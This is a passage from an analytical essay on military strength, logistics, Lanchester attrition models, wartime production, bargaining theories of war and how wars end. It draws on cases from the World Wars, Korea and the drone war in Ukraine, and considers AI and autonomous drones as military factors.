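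Small drones also carry very little. The US Marine Corps' TRV-150 can take about 68 kg up to 14 km. A company of 200 people would need 13 flights a day for food and water alone. In 1941 the average German division needed about 240 tonnes of supplies a day, which would take these drones about 3,500 flights. Drones of this size can carry supplies over the dangerous last few kilometres so that soldiers don't have to, but they cannot replace trucks, trains and ships.

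Autonomous equipment adds its own supply demands. Batteries store far less energy per kilogram than diesel, and an army has to charge them near the front. Computing requires relatively little fuel. A server with eight advanced AI chips draws around 10 kilowatts, which a diesel generator could supply with about 70 litres of fuel a day. An army that relies on a distant data centre saves that fuel but needs a data link, which the enemy can jam. Spare parts may be harder to supply. Wood and colleagues note that maintenance costs generally rise as equipment becomes more complex, and an army with dozens of drone models needs parts for each. The German army faced a similar problem in 1941, when its truck fleet included about 2,000 types of vehicle.

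AI also makes supplies easier to find and attack. In September 2024 Ukrainian drones blew up a large Russian ammunition depot at Toropets, nearly 500 km from Ukraine. Bolton and Nagl found that drones have also forced Russia to move supply dumps near the front further back. By the truck formula, moving a depot from 50 to 100 km behind the troops halves what the same trucks can deliver. An army can split its stores among many small sites, which AI may help it track, but it then needs more vehicles and guards.

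The same technology can therefore flatten one side's gradient and steepen the other's. In the example with strengths of 100 and 60, suppose B's drones raise A's loss of strength from 0.1 to 0.15 per kilometre while B's stays the same. The point where the two sides are equally strong moves from 700 km to 560 km from A, although A is as strong at home as before. To keep its original reach, A would have to use AI to cancel the effect of B's drones on its supply lines.

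Hacking is a partial exception, because distance does not make a computer network harder to attack. An attacker could stop trains or shut down fuel pumps without a supply line. But to hold territory afterwards, it would still need to get troops there and keep them supplied.

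## Attrition: when numbers and replacement outweigh quality

If neither side collapses in the first battles, the war becomes one of attrition, which a technically superior army can lose because it is too small or its factories produce too slowly.

### Lanchester's square law

Lanchester's square law, which the RAND team used to compare jets with drones, describes a battle in which every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Let R and G be the numbers of units on the red and green sides, and let r and g be how many enemy units each red or green unit destroys per day. Then

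dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it and how well they shoot. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides the first equation by the second, which removes time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

The quantity on the left stays the same throughout the battle, so if it starts positive, only green can run out of units. A side's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

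Suppose 1,000 units fight 2,000 enemy units, and each of the 1,000 is twice as effective as an enemy unit. The smaller force has a strength of 2 × 1,000², or 2 million, and the larger force has 2,000², or 4 million. The larger force wins, and because the difference of 2 million stays constant during the fight, it has √2,000,000, or about 1,414, units left at the end. The smaller force would need units four times as effective as the enemy's to get a draw.

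The smaller force can do better by fighting the enemy army one part at a time. MacKay shows that if an army has to fight in N equal parts, one after another, its strength falls to 1/N. If the 1,000 can catch the 2,000 in two halves, they fight to a draw. If they can catch them in thirds, they win with about 577 left. An invention that helps an army do this, such as a better sensor, may help more than a better gun.

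Lanchester also described fighting in which numbers do not have this extra effect. Gunners who cannot see individual targets fire into an area, and their shells hit more if more enemies are in it. Losses then depend on the numbers on both sides:

dR/dt = −gRG

dG/dt = −rRG

Now rR − gG stays constant, so quality and numbers count equally. Under this linear law, the 1,000 better units and the 2,000 ordinary ones fight to a draw. MacKay adds that a few far better units facing a huge enemy force may also fight under something like the linear law, at least early on, because they find targets everywhere while most of their opponents never get to use their weapons.

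### How well the laws fit real battles

The square law's best-known success is the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) reports an R² of 0.994 for the square law and 0.903 for the linear law, where 1 is a perfect fit. But many other versions of the equations also had an R² above 0.99, and the daily Japanese numbers come from the model because the data cover only the American side.

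In the fitted equations, each Japanese soldier, fighting from tunnels and bunkers, was about five times as effective as each American. The Americans sent in 73,000 troops against 21,500 Japanese. Squaring that ratio and dividing by five gives the Americans more than twice the Japanese fighting strength.

Lanchester's equations fit other battles much worse. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) cites two analyses of Kursk in 1943. One has an R² of 0.62 for the linear law and 0.29 for the square law, and the other has about 0.1 for both. In the paper's own analysis, a side's losses rose with its own numbers and had no clear connection with the enemy's. On most days, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was also unrelated to how many German soldiers were fighting, although the equations treat every soldier as a shooter. The Dupuy Institute's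 *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on historical data, none of which could establish the square law.

The laws are therefore more useful for showing which conditions favour numbers than for predicting who will win. Since armies usually spread out and hide, the square law probably exaggerates how badly a small, high-quality force would do.

### Why production rates decide long wars

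Lanchester's basic equations leave out reinforcements, which may not matter in an afternoon's battle but matter a great deal over several years. Suppose country A starts a war with 2,000 tanks and builds 100 a month, while country B starts with 1,000 and builds 300. The tanks are equally good, and each destroys k enemy tanks a month. If D is A's lead in tanks, adding production to the square-law equations gives

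dD/dt = kD − (B's monthly production − A's monthly production)

B builds 200 more tanks a month than A, so A's lead of 1,000 grows only if k is above 0.2. At k = 0.3, A destroys all of B's tanks in a little over four months. At k = 0.05, B catches up in just under six months and then pulls ahead. An early lead wins the war only if the leading side can destroy the enemy's tanks before the enemy's factories close the gap.

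Germany failed to defeat the Soviet Union in time. The production figures come from *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (2000), by the economic historian Mark Harrison.

| Year | German tanks | Soviet tanks | German combat aircraft | Soviet combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3,800 | 6,600 | 8,400 | 12,400 |
| 1942 | 6,200 | 24,700 | 11,600 | 21,700 |
| 1943 | 10,700 | 24,000 | 19,300 | 29,900 |
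| 1944 | 18,300 | 29,000 | 34,100 | 33,200 |

(Tanks include self-propelled guns.)

The Soviet Union built four times as many tanks as Germany in 1942, when the fighting between them was most evenly balanced. It did so even though the two countries had similar numbers of industrial workers before the war and the German workers were much more productive. Harrison attributes the Soviet lead to mass production. At the beginning of 1944, German factories were making 42 types of aircraft and 18 types of tank and armoured vehicle, while Soviet factories were making 18 and six. The German armed forces kept asking for improved and specialised models, and got fewer weapons as a result.

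Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, thinks Germany and Japan could have kept winning if numbers had been equal, because their forces were better trained and better led. These forces came close to victory by early 1942 and then delayed defeat for years, because the British and Americans needed about a three-to-one advantage to beat them. But from 1942 to 1944 the Allies made about five times as many tanks as their enemies and at least two and a half times as many combat aircraft.

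### O'Brien on losses before the battlefield

Production figures can also mislead, because many weapons never reach a battle. The historian Phillips O'Brien (2015), in the *Introduction* to *How the War Was Won*, claims the Second World War had no decisive battles. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research reveals air and sea strategy behind victory in WWII* (2015), O'Brien found that the Allies destroyed more than half the Axis equipment before it reached the battlefield. They sank ships carrying raw materials, bombed factories, and cut off the fuel that pilots needed for training.

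Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2024) reports that Germany lost about 15,300 aircraft at the front in 1944 and another 15,000 or so elsewhere. Bombing had forced aircraft production into cramped underground factories, where quality fell, and badly trained pilots crashed or got lost. Up to half of the Japanese aircraft on their way to some forward bases never arrived.

Germany's Me 262 jet, which RAND rated about nine times as lethal as the American P-51, had the same problems. Germany built 1,400 and lost about half outside combat. Under the square law, halving a force's numbers cuts its strength to a quarter, so the nine-to-one advantage shrinks to little more than two to one.

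O'Brien contrasts these losses with those in famous battles. The Germans lost about 350 armoured vehicles in the ten fiercest days at Kursk and built more than 12,000 that year. The University of Glasgow puts German tank losses at Kursk and El Alamein together at 0.3% of a year's armaments output, but this makes the losses look too small, because the output includes aircraft, submarines and all other armaments. In the two months around Kursk, Germany lost 1,331 armoured vehicles on the whole eastern front, or about 11% of a year's production of such vehicles. Its factories could still replace them in less than two months.

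In *World War II*, a review of O'Brien's book, Harrison (2015) accepts much of this but objects that O'Brien undervalues people and territory. Germany lost 800,000 men in the battle of Stalingrad, whom factories could not replace. Airfields and factories need land, so the infantry still had to take the enemy's country. If the Soviet Union had lost, the war at sea and in the air would have become much harder for the Allies. Harrison concludes that no single front decided the war. But his objection strengthens the case that replacement matters, since soldiers are harder to replace than tanks.

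### Is decisive battle an illusion?

In *The Allure of Battle* (2017), the historian Cathal Nolan extends the argument to the major wars between great powers from the Hundred Years War to 1945. He finds that even crushing victories seldom settled them (Peaty 2020, *Review of The Allure of Battle*). Governments kept planning for short wars anyway. Nolan argues that these plans usually failed because modern wars involve whole societies, whose passions rise once they have lost lives and money (Boston University, *The Allure of Battle*).

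Peaty finds the case strong but mentions some exceptions. Napoleon never recovered from Waterloo, the wars of German unification were short, and the wars of 1967 in the Middle East and 1991 in Iraq went about as quickly as the winners had planned. The fall of France in 1940 is perhaps the hardest exception for Nolan to explain, because Germany beat a great power in six weeks, before French industry could make much difference.

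Replacement helps explain these exceptions, because a battle can decide a war if the loser cannot replace its losses before the winner exploits them. Japan lost four aircraft carriers at Midway in 1942, and it needed two years or more to build a large one. Even O'Brien considers Midway close to decisive, according to Balloons to Drones' *#BookReview*. Nolan is probably right about great powers, which usually have reserves and room to retreat, but weaker states are less likely to survive a bad start.

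### Attrition in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have both greatly increased drone production without either gaining a large lead. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). In June a Russian deputy prime minister said that Russian companies could build more than 15,000 small attack drones a day, as many as they had built in a month in 2023. That would be about 5.5 million a year, according to Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026). Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* puts Ukraine's advantage in attack drones at the front at only 1.3 to one.

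Russia has not done to Ukraine's drone industry what the Allies did to German aircraft production. Expansión's *Ucrania convierte los drones en una industria que redefine su guerra* (2026) finds that Russian strikes have not significantly reduced Ukraine's ability to build and launch drones. Small drones are much easier to assemble in scattered workshops than fighter planes are, and Ukraine also gets help from countries that Russia isn't bombing.

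Drones now cause most of the casualties. In November, Ukraine's General Staff counted 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded, the most in any month of the war. If Ukraine builds about 830,000 drones a month, that is roughly eight casualties per hundred drones. The same crude method gives about six for 2025, so most of the increase in casualties seems to have come from having more drones.

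Despite these heavy losses, Russia has captured very little land. According to 112.ua's *Russian troops increased the pace of their offensive in 2025*, it took 3,604 square kilometres in 2024 (about 300 a month) and 4,831 in 2025 (about 400 a month). Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November* gives an average of 10.5 square kilometres a month since May 2026. Russia holds about 19% of Ukraine, including Crimea and the parts of the Donbas that its allies controlled before 2022.

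Fakty ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026) gives detailed November figures from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Russia made a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres and suffered about 3,400 casualties for each one, compared with 78 in 2025. The net figure exaggerates the change, because Russia took about 197 square kilometres but lost almost as much elsewhere. It suffered about 350 casualties per square kilometre taken, still more than four times the 2025 figure.

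Russian troops have been trying to take the town of Kostiantynivka for more than a year. In November they also failed to cut the road between Dobropillia and Kramatorsk. Zelensky says Ukraine has regained 875 square kilometres around Oleksandrivka since January, Infobae reports in *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026). Russian assault groups once had dozens of people but now often have only a few because drones watch the front so closely, according to a Ukrainian serviceman interviewed in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

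Ukraine's count of Russian casualties may be too high, and Ukraine's own losses are even less certain. The best figure for Ukrainian losses in Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Dec. 3, 2025* (2025) was Donald Trump's December 2024 estimate of 400,000 killed or injured. For Russian losses, the report card used an American general's estimate of more than 790,000 by April 2025.

Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia recruited roughly 35,000 soldiers a month in 2025. If the November count is roughly right, Russia's army is shrinking unless recruitment has risen sharply. A front line that barely moves can conceal the decline for a long time. In July 1918 German troops were less than 100 km from Paris, but Germany signed an armistice four months later.

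### What it costs to stop an attack

A defender can also lose a contest of attrition by spending too much on each successful defence. The cost-exchange ratio is what one side spends on an attack divided by what the other spends to stop it. If a defender fires a $500,000 interceptor at a $50,000 drone, the ratio is 0.1, which looks very bad for the defender.

But the defender is also protecting something. Suppose the drone is flying towards a power station, where a hit would do $5 million of damage, and has a 40% chance of hitting if nobody shoots at it. The expected damage is $2 million. An interceptor that works 90% of the time prevents $1.8 million of that, so firing it leaves the defender $1.3 million better off. Firing makes sense whenever

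chance of interception × expected damage > cost of the interceptor

The attack still costs the defender far more than the attacker. For each $50,000 drone, the defender pays $500,000 for the interceptor and faces another $200,000 of expected damage from the drones that get through, a total of $700,000. A defender that makes the right choice every time could therefore run out of money first, unless it is much richer than the attacker or can attack the launchers and factories.

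A defender may run out of interceptors before it runs out of money, a danger the United States faced in its war with Iran. If a country builds 50 interceptors a month and its enemy builds 500 drones, each interceptor it fires leaves one fewer for later, when a more valuable target may be in danger.

Cheaper interceptors help with both problems. Suppose the defender first sends a $5,000 interceptor drone against each attacking drone, stops 60% of them, and uses the $500,000 missile only against the rest. The average cost per attacking drone falls from $500,000 to $205,000. Ukraine has developed such interceptors, while Russia has added faster, jet-powered attack drones (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*).

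### When cheap autonomous weapons could make attrition quick

Attrition in Ukraine is slow partly because most drones need pilots. Portal Obronny reports that Russia plans to expand its drone forces from 101,000 people to 165,500 by the end of 2026 and has cut pilot training from three months to two. A state that made ten million drones a year, or about 27,000 a day, and didn't need pilots for them could save up a month's production and launch more than 800,000 at once. In the tank example, this would be like raising k thirtyfold for a day, which would be too fast for the enemy's factories to replace the losses.

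The American naval analyst Wayne Hughes modelled this kind of fighting between warships that fire missiles in salvos. Suppose each ship fires four accurate missiles, can shoot down three, and is out of action after two hits. If 12 ships fight ten, the larger fleet fires 48 missiles and the smaller one stops 30, so 18 get through and put nine ships out of action. The smaller fleet fires 40 and the larger one stops 36, so the larger fleet loses only two ships. A 20% lead in numbers is enough for a rout because each fleet can stop only a fixed number of missiles, and every missile beyond that number hits.

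Firing first can matter even more than numbers. If two fleets of ten ships meet and one surprises the other, its 40 missiles put five enemy ships out of action. The remaining five can fire back only 20 missiles, and the first fleet can stop 30. An AI system that finds the enemy a few minutes sooner could therefore be worth more than a larger stockpile.

On land, such an attack would work only if the drones could find their targets. Ships at sea are few and fairly easy to count, whereas an army can scatter hundreds of thousands of people and vehicles among buildings, forests and decoys. If each drone had a 1% chance of finding a worthwhile target, 800,000 drones would make about 8,000 attacks. That would be a disaster for any army, but one with several hundred thousand soldiers could survive it. A 20% chance would mean 160,000 attacks, and few armies could go on fighting. The attack would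 also work only if the enemy had no similar force ready to strike back, and neither Russia nor Ukraine can currently count on that.

The attacker would then have to occupy the ground. Zelensky said in April 2026 that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time in the war, and that its defenders had surrendered. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year. Controlling a city whose inhabitants do not want to surrender is still much harder than taking one position.

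## War as an instrument of policy and why most wars stop short of total victory

A state strong enough to wear its enemy down completely may still choose to stop earlier. Conquering and governing a whole country requires far more resources than seizing a province, and a government that wants only the province has little reason to conquer the rest.

### Clausewitz on war in theory and in practice

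Clausewitz defined war as an act of violence meant to make an opponent do our will. In the first chapter of *On War*, he considered what would happen if nothing restrained that violence. If one side used more force, the other would have to do the same or lose. Neither would be safe until it had disarmed the other, because an enemy who can still fight may yet win. Each would also try to exceed the other's numbers and determination, until both were using everything they had. By this reasoning, every war should go on until one side is helpless.

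He thought this would happen in reality only under three conditions. The war would have to break out suddenly, unconnected to earlier politics. A single blow, or several at once, would have to decide it. And the result would have to be final, so that nobody needed to think about what came next. People who expect a lead in AI to bring world domination are in effect predicting a war that meets at least the last two conditions.

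Countries rarely come close to fighting with everything they have. Governments watch each other for years and can guess how hard the other will try, so they seldom prepare for the worst case. An army can march within days, but a country cannot use all its fortresses, rivers and people at once, and allies often join only after the fighting has started. Defeat also may not be final. Austria beat the Kingdom of Sardinia in 1849, but ten years later Sardinia gained most of Lombardy from Austria with French help.

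War is also slower in practice than in theory. Clausewitz's term "friction" covers the bad weather, tiredness, accidents and misunderstandings that make even simple things difficult in war. Long pauses are common too, and they give governments time to reconsider. Pauses occur partly because defending is easier than attacking, so a commander may prefer to wait even when time favours the enemy. Commanders also tend to overestimate opponents they know little about.

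A government's aim in a war, which Clausewitz called the political object, determines how much effort it makes. If it demands little, the enemy will probably resist less, and the government will give up its aim more easily. Aims can range from destroying the enemy state to taking a province or merely posting an army to keep watch. Clausewitz thought a government should make peace once the effort outweighs the value of the object.

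Suppose a government values a province at 100 and has already spent 60 trying to take it. Spending another 40 would give it a 50% chance of success. It should carry on, because the expected gain of 50 is more than the 40 it would still have to spend. If the chance falls to 30%, the expected gain is only 30 and it should stop, even though it has gained nothing from the first 60. Real governments often find stopping very hard, partly because they have to explain the losses to their own people.

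However, the value of the political object is not fixed. Clausewitz observed that the same object can affect two peoples very differently, and that a trivial quarrel can cause an explosion between nations that already hate each other.

In a note of July 1827, Clausewitz planned to revise all of *On War* around two kinds of war. In one, a state tries to overthrow its enemy so that it can dictate the peace. In the other, it wants only some land along the frontier, to keep or to trade away in the peace talks. He died in 1831 with little of the revision done, and much of the book still reads as if Napoleon's great campaigns were the only proper kind of war. But in the note he treats a war for frontier land as a real war with a smaller aim. Even a complete victory in such a war wins only a small part of what the loser has.

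### Is war always political?

*On War* became especially influential in the United States after the Vietnam War. According to Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works*, the Naval War College adopted *On War* as a key text in 1976, and the air force and army colleges followed by 1981. Two well-known historians then attacked its central idea.

John Keegan opened *A History of Warfare* (1993) by denying that war is the continuation of policy. He argued that people fought for thousands of years before there were states or diplomats, and that they often fought as their culture taught them to, even when it harmed them. The Mamluk horsemen who ruled Egypt despised firearms and lost their empire in 1517 to an Ottoman army that used them. In *The Transformation of War* (1991), Martin van Creveld argued that Clausewitz's picture of a government directing an army on behalf of a people suits only a few centuries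 of European history. Militias and religious movements often have no clear division between government, army and people. Some people fight because they like fighting, and people who believe they are fighting for their existence do not weigh costs against benefits.

Defenders of Clausewitz reply that his German word *Politik* means politics as well as policy, so two clans fighting over pasture are engaged in politics even though neither is a state. These defenders also argue that van Creveld misread the "trinity" at the end of the first chapter. Clausewitz describes war there as a mixture of hatred, chance and reason, which he links only loosely to the people, the army and the government, so the description can also fit a war fought by a militia.

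The reply works, but if every motive counts as political, we learn very little from the claim that war is political. The more useful claim is that people fight harder and longer for things they value more, and van Creveld's examples fit that quite well. He is right that some fighters will not settle for anything the enemy could offer. That can make a war more total, but it can also keep a stronger army from winning, because nobody on the other side will sign a peace.

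### Fearon's bargaining model

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight at all when they could agree on the likely result beforehand and save themselves the cost. In his model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, A can expect p − a from the war and B can expect 1 − p − b. Both therefore prefer a peaceful division to war if A's share lies between

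p − a and p + b

If the war costs each side 0.1 and they are equally strong, this range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A then gets a better weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.7, the range moves to between 0.6 and 0.8. If the two had been splitting the prize evenly, A would now rather fight than accept half, so B has to give up at least another 0.1 to avoid war. If A makes a single offer that B can only accept or refuse, it can demand 0.8. The weapon can therefore gain A up to 0.3 of the prize without fighting, but B keeps at least 0.2.

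The contest formula from the first section shows how much stronger A has to be in each case.

| A's chance of winning | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Strength A needs at m = 1 | At m = 3 | At m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | equal to B's | equal | equal |
| 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 2.3 times B's | 1.3 times | 1.09 times |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 9 times | 2.1 times | 1.25 times |

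The model assumes that the winner of a war takes the whole prize, yet the two sides usually end up dividing it. But the last row shows that once A's chance of winning reaches 0.9, B would do no worse by handing over the whole prize than by fighting. If war would cost B 0.3 instead of 0.1, a chance of 0.7 is enough. A state with a moderate lead could therefore get everything from a rival that had much more to lose from fighting. New technology can also lower the costs of war for the side that has it. If robots cut A's costs from 0.1 to 0.02, the smallest share A will accept when its chance of winning is 0.7 rises from 0.6 to 0.68.

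Fearon measures costs relative to what is at stake, which brings the model close to Clausewitz. A war that costs 10 has a relative cost of 0.1 if the prize is worth 100, but 0.5 if it is worth 20. A state with a 70% chance of winning would insist on at least 60% of the larger prize but settle for as little as 20% of the smaller one.

### When bargaining fails

States may go to war over a prize because it is hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over who should become king of Spain, and two candidates could hardly have shared the throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the others, because states can usually add money or concessions on other matters. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President William McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Two states could also, in theory, draw lots for a prize they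 cannot split, as Mafia bosses have done with building contracts, but this works only if the loser honors the result.

Secrets make a settlement harder to reach. Suppose A has a new weapon and believes its chance of winning is 0.75, while B has not seen the weapon and still thinks the odds are even. If war costs each side 0.1, A will not accept less than 0.65 and B will not give A more than 0.6, so they cannot agree even though both are behaving reasonably. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then find a countermeasure, or might not believe A, since every state wants its rivals to think it is strong.

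This happened before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it could not show the Russians how it planned to win without spoiling the plan. The Russians learned how strong Japan was by fighting it instead. After a defeat at Mukden and the loss of a fleet at Tsushima, the Tsar agreed to talks, and the two sides ended the war after a month of meetings in New Hampshire. Japan gained control of Korea, southern Manchuria and half the island of Sakhalin, but it had to drop its demand for money, and the Tsar kept his throne.

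Cyberweapons make this problem worse. The Hoover Institution essay that cites Dupuy's marching speeds also notes that a cyberweapon would almost certainly lose its value if its owner disclosed what it was. A nuclear missile, by contrast, still works after being displayed in a parade. A state that leads in hacking may therefore be unable to use its lead to get a better settlement without actually using its cyberweapons.

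States can also agree about their strength and still misjudge how much the other side cares. Suppose A and B have even chances of winning a prize worth 1, and war would cost A 0.1. A thinks there is a 75% chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 25% chance that it would cost B only 0.1. A can safely demand 0.6 of the prize, because B would accept that in either case. If A demands 0.8, it has a 75% chance of getting it and a 25% chance of a war worth 0.4 to A, for an average of 0.7. A rational government would therefore make the larger demand and accept a one-in-four risk of war.

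The last obstacle is that a state may be unable to make a promise its rival can trust. Suppose A and B are equally strong now, but A will have a better weapon next year. B can expect 0.4 from fighting today. If it waits, A's chance of winning rises to 0.7 and B may be left with 0.2. A could promise not to use its new strength, but *Words of War*, a study of wartime diplomacy by the political scientist Eric Min, explains that a rising state cannot make such a promise convincing because it will have good reason to break it once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that the change in power does not cause the war by itself. If A could bind itself to the old terms, B would have no need to attack.

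These obstacles help explain wars after they happen but don't predict them well. States always have secrets and can always break promises, yet most disputes do not lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### The short-war beliefs of 1914

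New technology can make both governments too confident to recognize settlements that each would prefer to war. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that aggressors often attack because they think they know how to win quickly and fairly easily, frequently by using a new technology.

In 1914, the German army had excellent railways and plenty of modern weapons, and its war plan allowed about six weeks to beat France before most of its troops turned east against Russia. But trains could take the invaders only as far as the border region, and most had to walk from there, while the French could still move troops towards Paris by rail. The Germans retreated from the Marne in September, and the war lasted four years and killed about 10 million people.

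In 1903 Ferdinand Foch, the French officer who later commanded the Allied armies, argued that better rifles helped the attacker, but his calculation left out the defenders' cover. If 2,000 attackers face 1,000 defenders and every rifle fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every rifle fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. The ratio is two to one in both cases, but at the faster rate the defenders can fire 10,000 bullets a minute from behind cover at attackers running across open ground.

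Not everyone expected a short war in 1914. The Polish banker Jan Bloch had predicted in 1898 that modern firepower would lead to entrenched armies and years of exhaustion. Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, expected the war to last at least three years, and even the chief of the German general staff privately doubted that it would be short. Some German leaders wanted to fight then mainly because they thought Russia would be too strong a few years later. This motive fits the problem of untrustworthy promises better than it fits false optimism.

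German leaders also misjudged who would fight. In July the Russian foreign minister warned them that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. Fearon quotes the German foreign secretary predicting "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Berlin could learn very little from the warning alone, because Russia would have issued the same one if it had been bluffing.

Brookings sees similar overconfidence in the American war in Vietnam, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It warns that a partial advantage in AI could tempt a government into the same mistake, for example by seeming to offer a quick way to kill or cut off the enemy's leaders. Most of its examples are wars that went badly, so they cannot show how often such expectations are correct. Prussia in 1866 and Israel in 1967 also expected to win quickly, and they did. But a government that expects a quick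 victory usually cannot tell beforehand whether it will get one.

### Korea, 1950 to 1953

Korea had been divided along the 38th parallel since 1945. When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, its leader, Kim Il-sung, expected to win within a month, according to *Words of War*. By August his army had driven the South Koreans and Americans back to the area around Busan, in the far south. The United Nations set up an American-led command to repel the attack.

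American officials were considering a larger aim, unifying Korea by force, while their troops were still retreating. In early September, Lay (1950) sent the National Security Council a draft report, *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea*, which supported this aim only if it carried no substantial risk of war with China or the Soviet Union. The draft would have allowed only South Korean troops near the Chinese border and stopped the advance if major Chinese or Soviet forces entered the North. It described Chinese entry as unlikely.

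On 15 September, General Douglas MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front. The North Koreans fled back to the 38th parallel within two weeks. The UN command had achieved its original purpose, but it then set out to eliminate the North Korean state. Success made the conditions in the draft look less important, and on 24 October MacArthur lifted the restrictions on sending American troops to the border.

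China had been wavering over whether to intervene. Early on 3 October its prime minister, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Officials in Washington largely dismissed this as a bluff. Yet in a telegram to Stalin reported that same day (Wilson Center Digital Archive), Mao Zedong wrote that China had planned to send several divisions but was now having second thoughts. The Americans might therefore have misjudged what China would do even with good intelligence on Mao's thinking.

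Mao soon changed his mind. On 8 October he told Stalin that he had appointed a commander and that troops might start to cross in about a week (Mao, 1950, *Telegram from Mao Zedong to Filippov (Stalin)*). According to *Ciphered Telegram, Roshchin to Filippov (Stalin)* (Roshchin, 1950), which the Soviet ambassador sent five days later, one reason was that Chinese leaders believed American troops on the border would be a constant menace to north-eastern China, where much of the country's heavy industry was. The United States could promise not to invade, but nothing would have made it keep that promise once its army was there. Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered compared with Mao's wish to spread revolution and to win Soviet protection and aid.

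MacArthur began an offensive on 24 November that he hoped would bring the troops home by Christmas. The next day a Chinese army of more than 300,000, most of which had entered Korea unnoticed, began its main attack. The UN forces had gone well past their culminating point and retreated a long way. They lost Seoul in January and retook it in March, and by June 1951 the front had settled near the 38th parallel. In the first year the Americans had about 73,600 casualties and the South Koreans about 180,000, while *Words of War* puts Chinese and North Korean casualties at more than 1.1 million.

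In the Korean War, the United States had better weapons, control of most of the sky and a stockpile of around 300 atomic bombs. President Truman did not use the bombs, and he dismissed General MacArthur in April 1951 for publicly demanding a wider war with China. Truman feared a war with the Soviet Union, and America's allies were alarmed. China and the Soviet Union were also unwilling to use their full strength in Korea. Mao called his soldiers volunteers, and Soviet pilots flew secretly.

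By the middle of 1951 both sides in the Korean War had privately concluded that they could not win outright, but they needed two more years and over 700 meetings to end the war. They agreed on a dividing line in November 1951 but could not agree on returning prisoners. The UN command refused to send back those who did not want to go, while China and North Korea insisted that all of them be returned. Stalin encouraged his allies to hold out because the war was draining American resources. China suffered half its casualties after the talks began.

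Stalin died in March 1953, and the new Soviet leaders wanted the war over. The new American president, Dwight Eisenhower, had also raised the possibility of using atomic weapons, though it is hard to know how much this mattered. The two sides signed an armistice on 27 July. The front line became the border, slightly south of the 38th parallel in the west and north of it in the east. *U.S. Objectives and Courses of Action in Korea* (Lay), a later policy paper, still listed unification as the long-range American objective, but the immediate objective was only to stay strong in the South.

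If the UN forces had stopped at the 38th parallel in October 1950, they might have had roughly the border of the 1953 armistice almost three years earlier. It might not have lasted, since North Korea could have rebuilt its army and invaded again. But the attempt to take all of Korea brought China, a much stronger enemy, into the war and gained the UN side very little.

### How interstate wars end

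Min finds that two-thirds of the wars between states over the past two centuries ended with a negotiated agreement. The data in *Words of War* cover 92 wars from 1823 to 2003 and 189 rounds of talks, 49 of which (26%) led directly to the end of the fighting. Talks succeeded 34% of the time when the warring states had sought them themselves and 15% of the time when outsiders had pressed them to negotiate. Talks were more likely to bring peace when one side was clearly winning. A visible military advantage can therefore help end a war, because both governments can see roughly what a fair bargain would be.

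A negotiated ending can still be a heavy defeat, because a formal surrender counts as an agreement. Six wars discussed in *Words of War* had very different outcomes.

| War | Result | The losing government |
|---|---|---|
| Austria and Sardinia, 1848–49 | Sardinia gave up its attempt to take northern Italy | Its king abdicated, but the state survived |
| Russia and Japan, 1904–05 | Japan gained Korea, southern Manchuria and half of Sakhalin | Survived |
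| Guatemala against El Salvador and Honduras, 1906 | Peace after two days of talks | No clear loser |
| Korea, 1950–53 | A border close to the old one | No clear loser |
| Uganda and Tanzania, 1978–79 | Tanzania took the Ugandan capital | Tanzanian troops overthrew it |
| Argentina and Britain, 1982 | Britain recovered the Falkland Islands | Its leader fell from power at home within days |

Only Tanzania overthrew the enemy government by force. But six wars are too few to establish how often this happens, and broader counts show that total defeat is a real danger. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counts 66 states that ceased to exist between 1816 and 2000, about 50 of them through violence. Many were small states that a larger neighbour absorbed, and such deaths have been very rare since 1945. Removing a government is more common. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes counts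 120 leaders whom foreign powers removed between 1816 and 2011, although some of these interventions were too small to count as wars.

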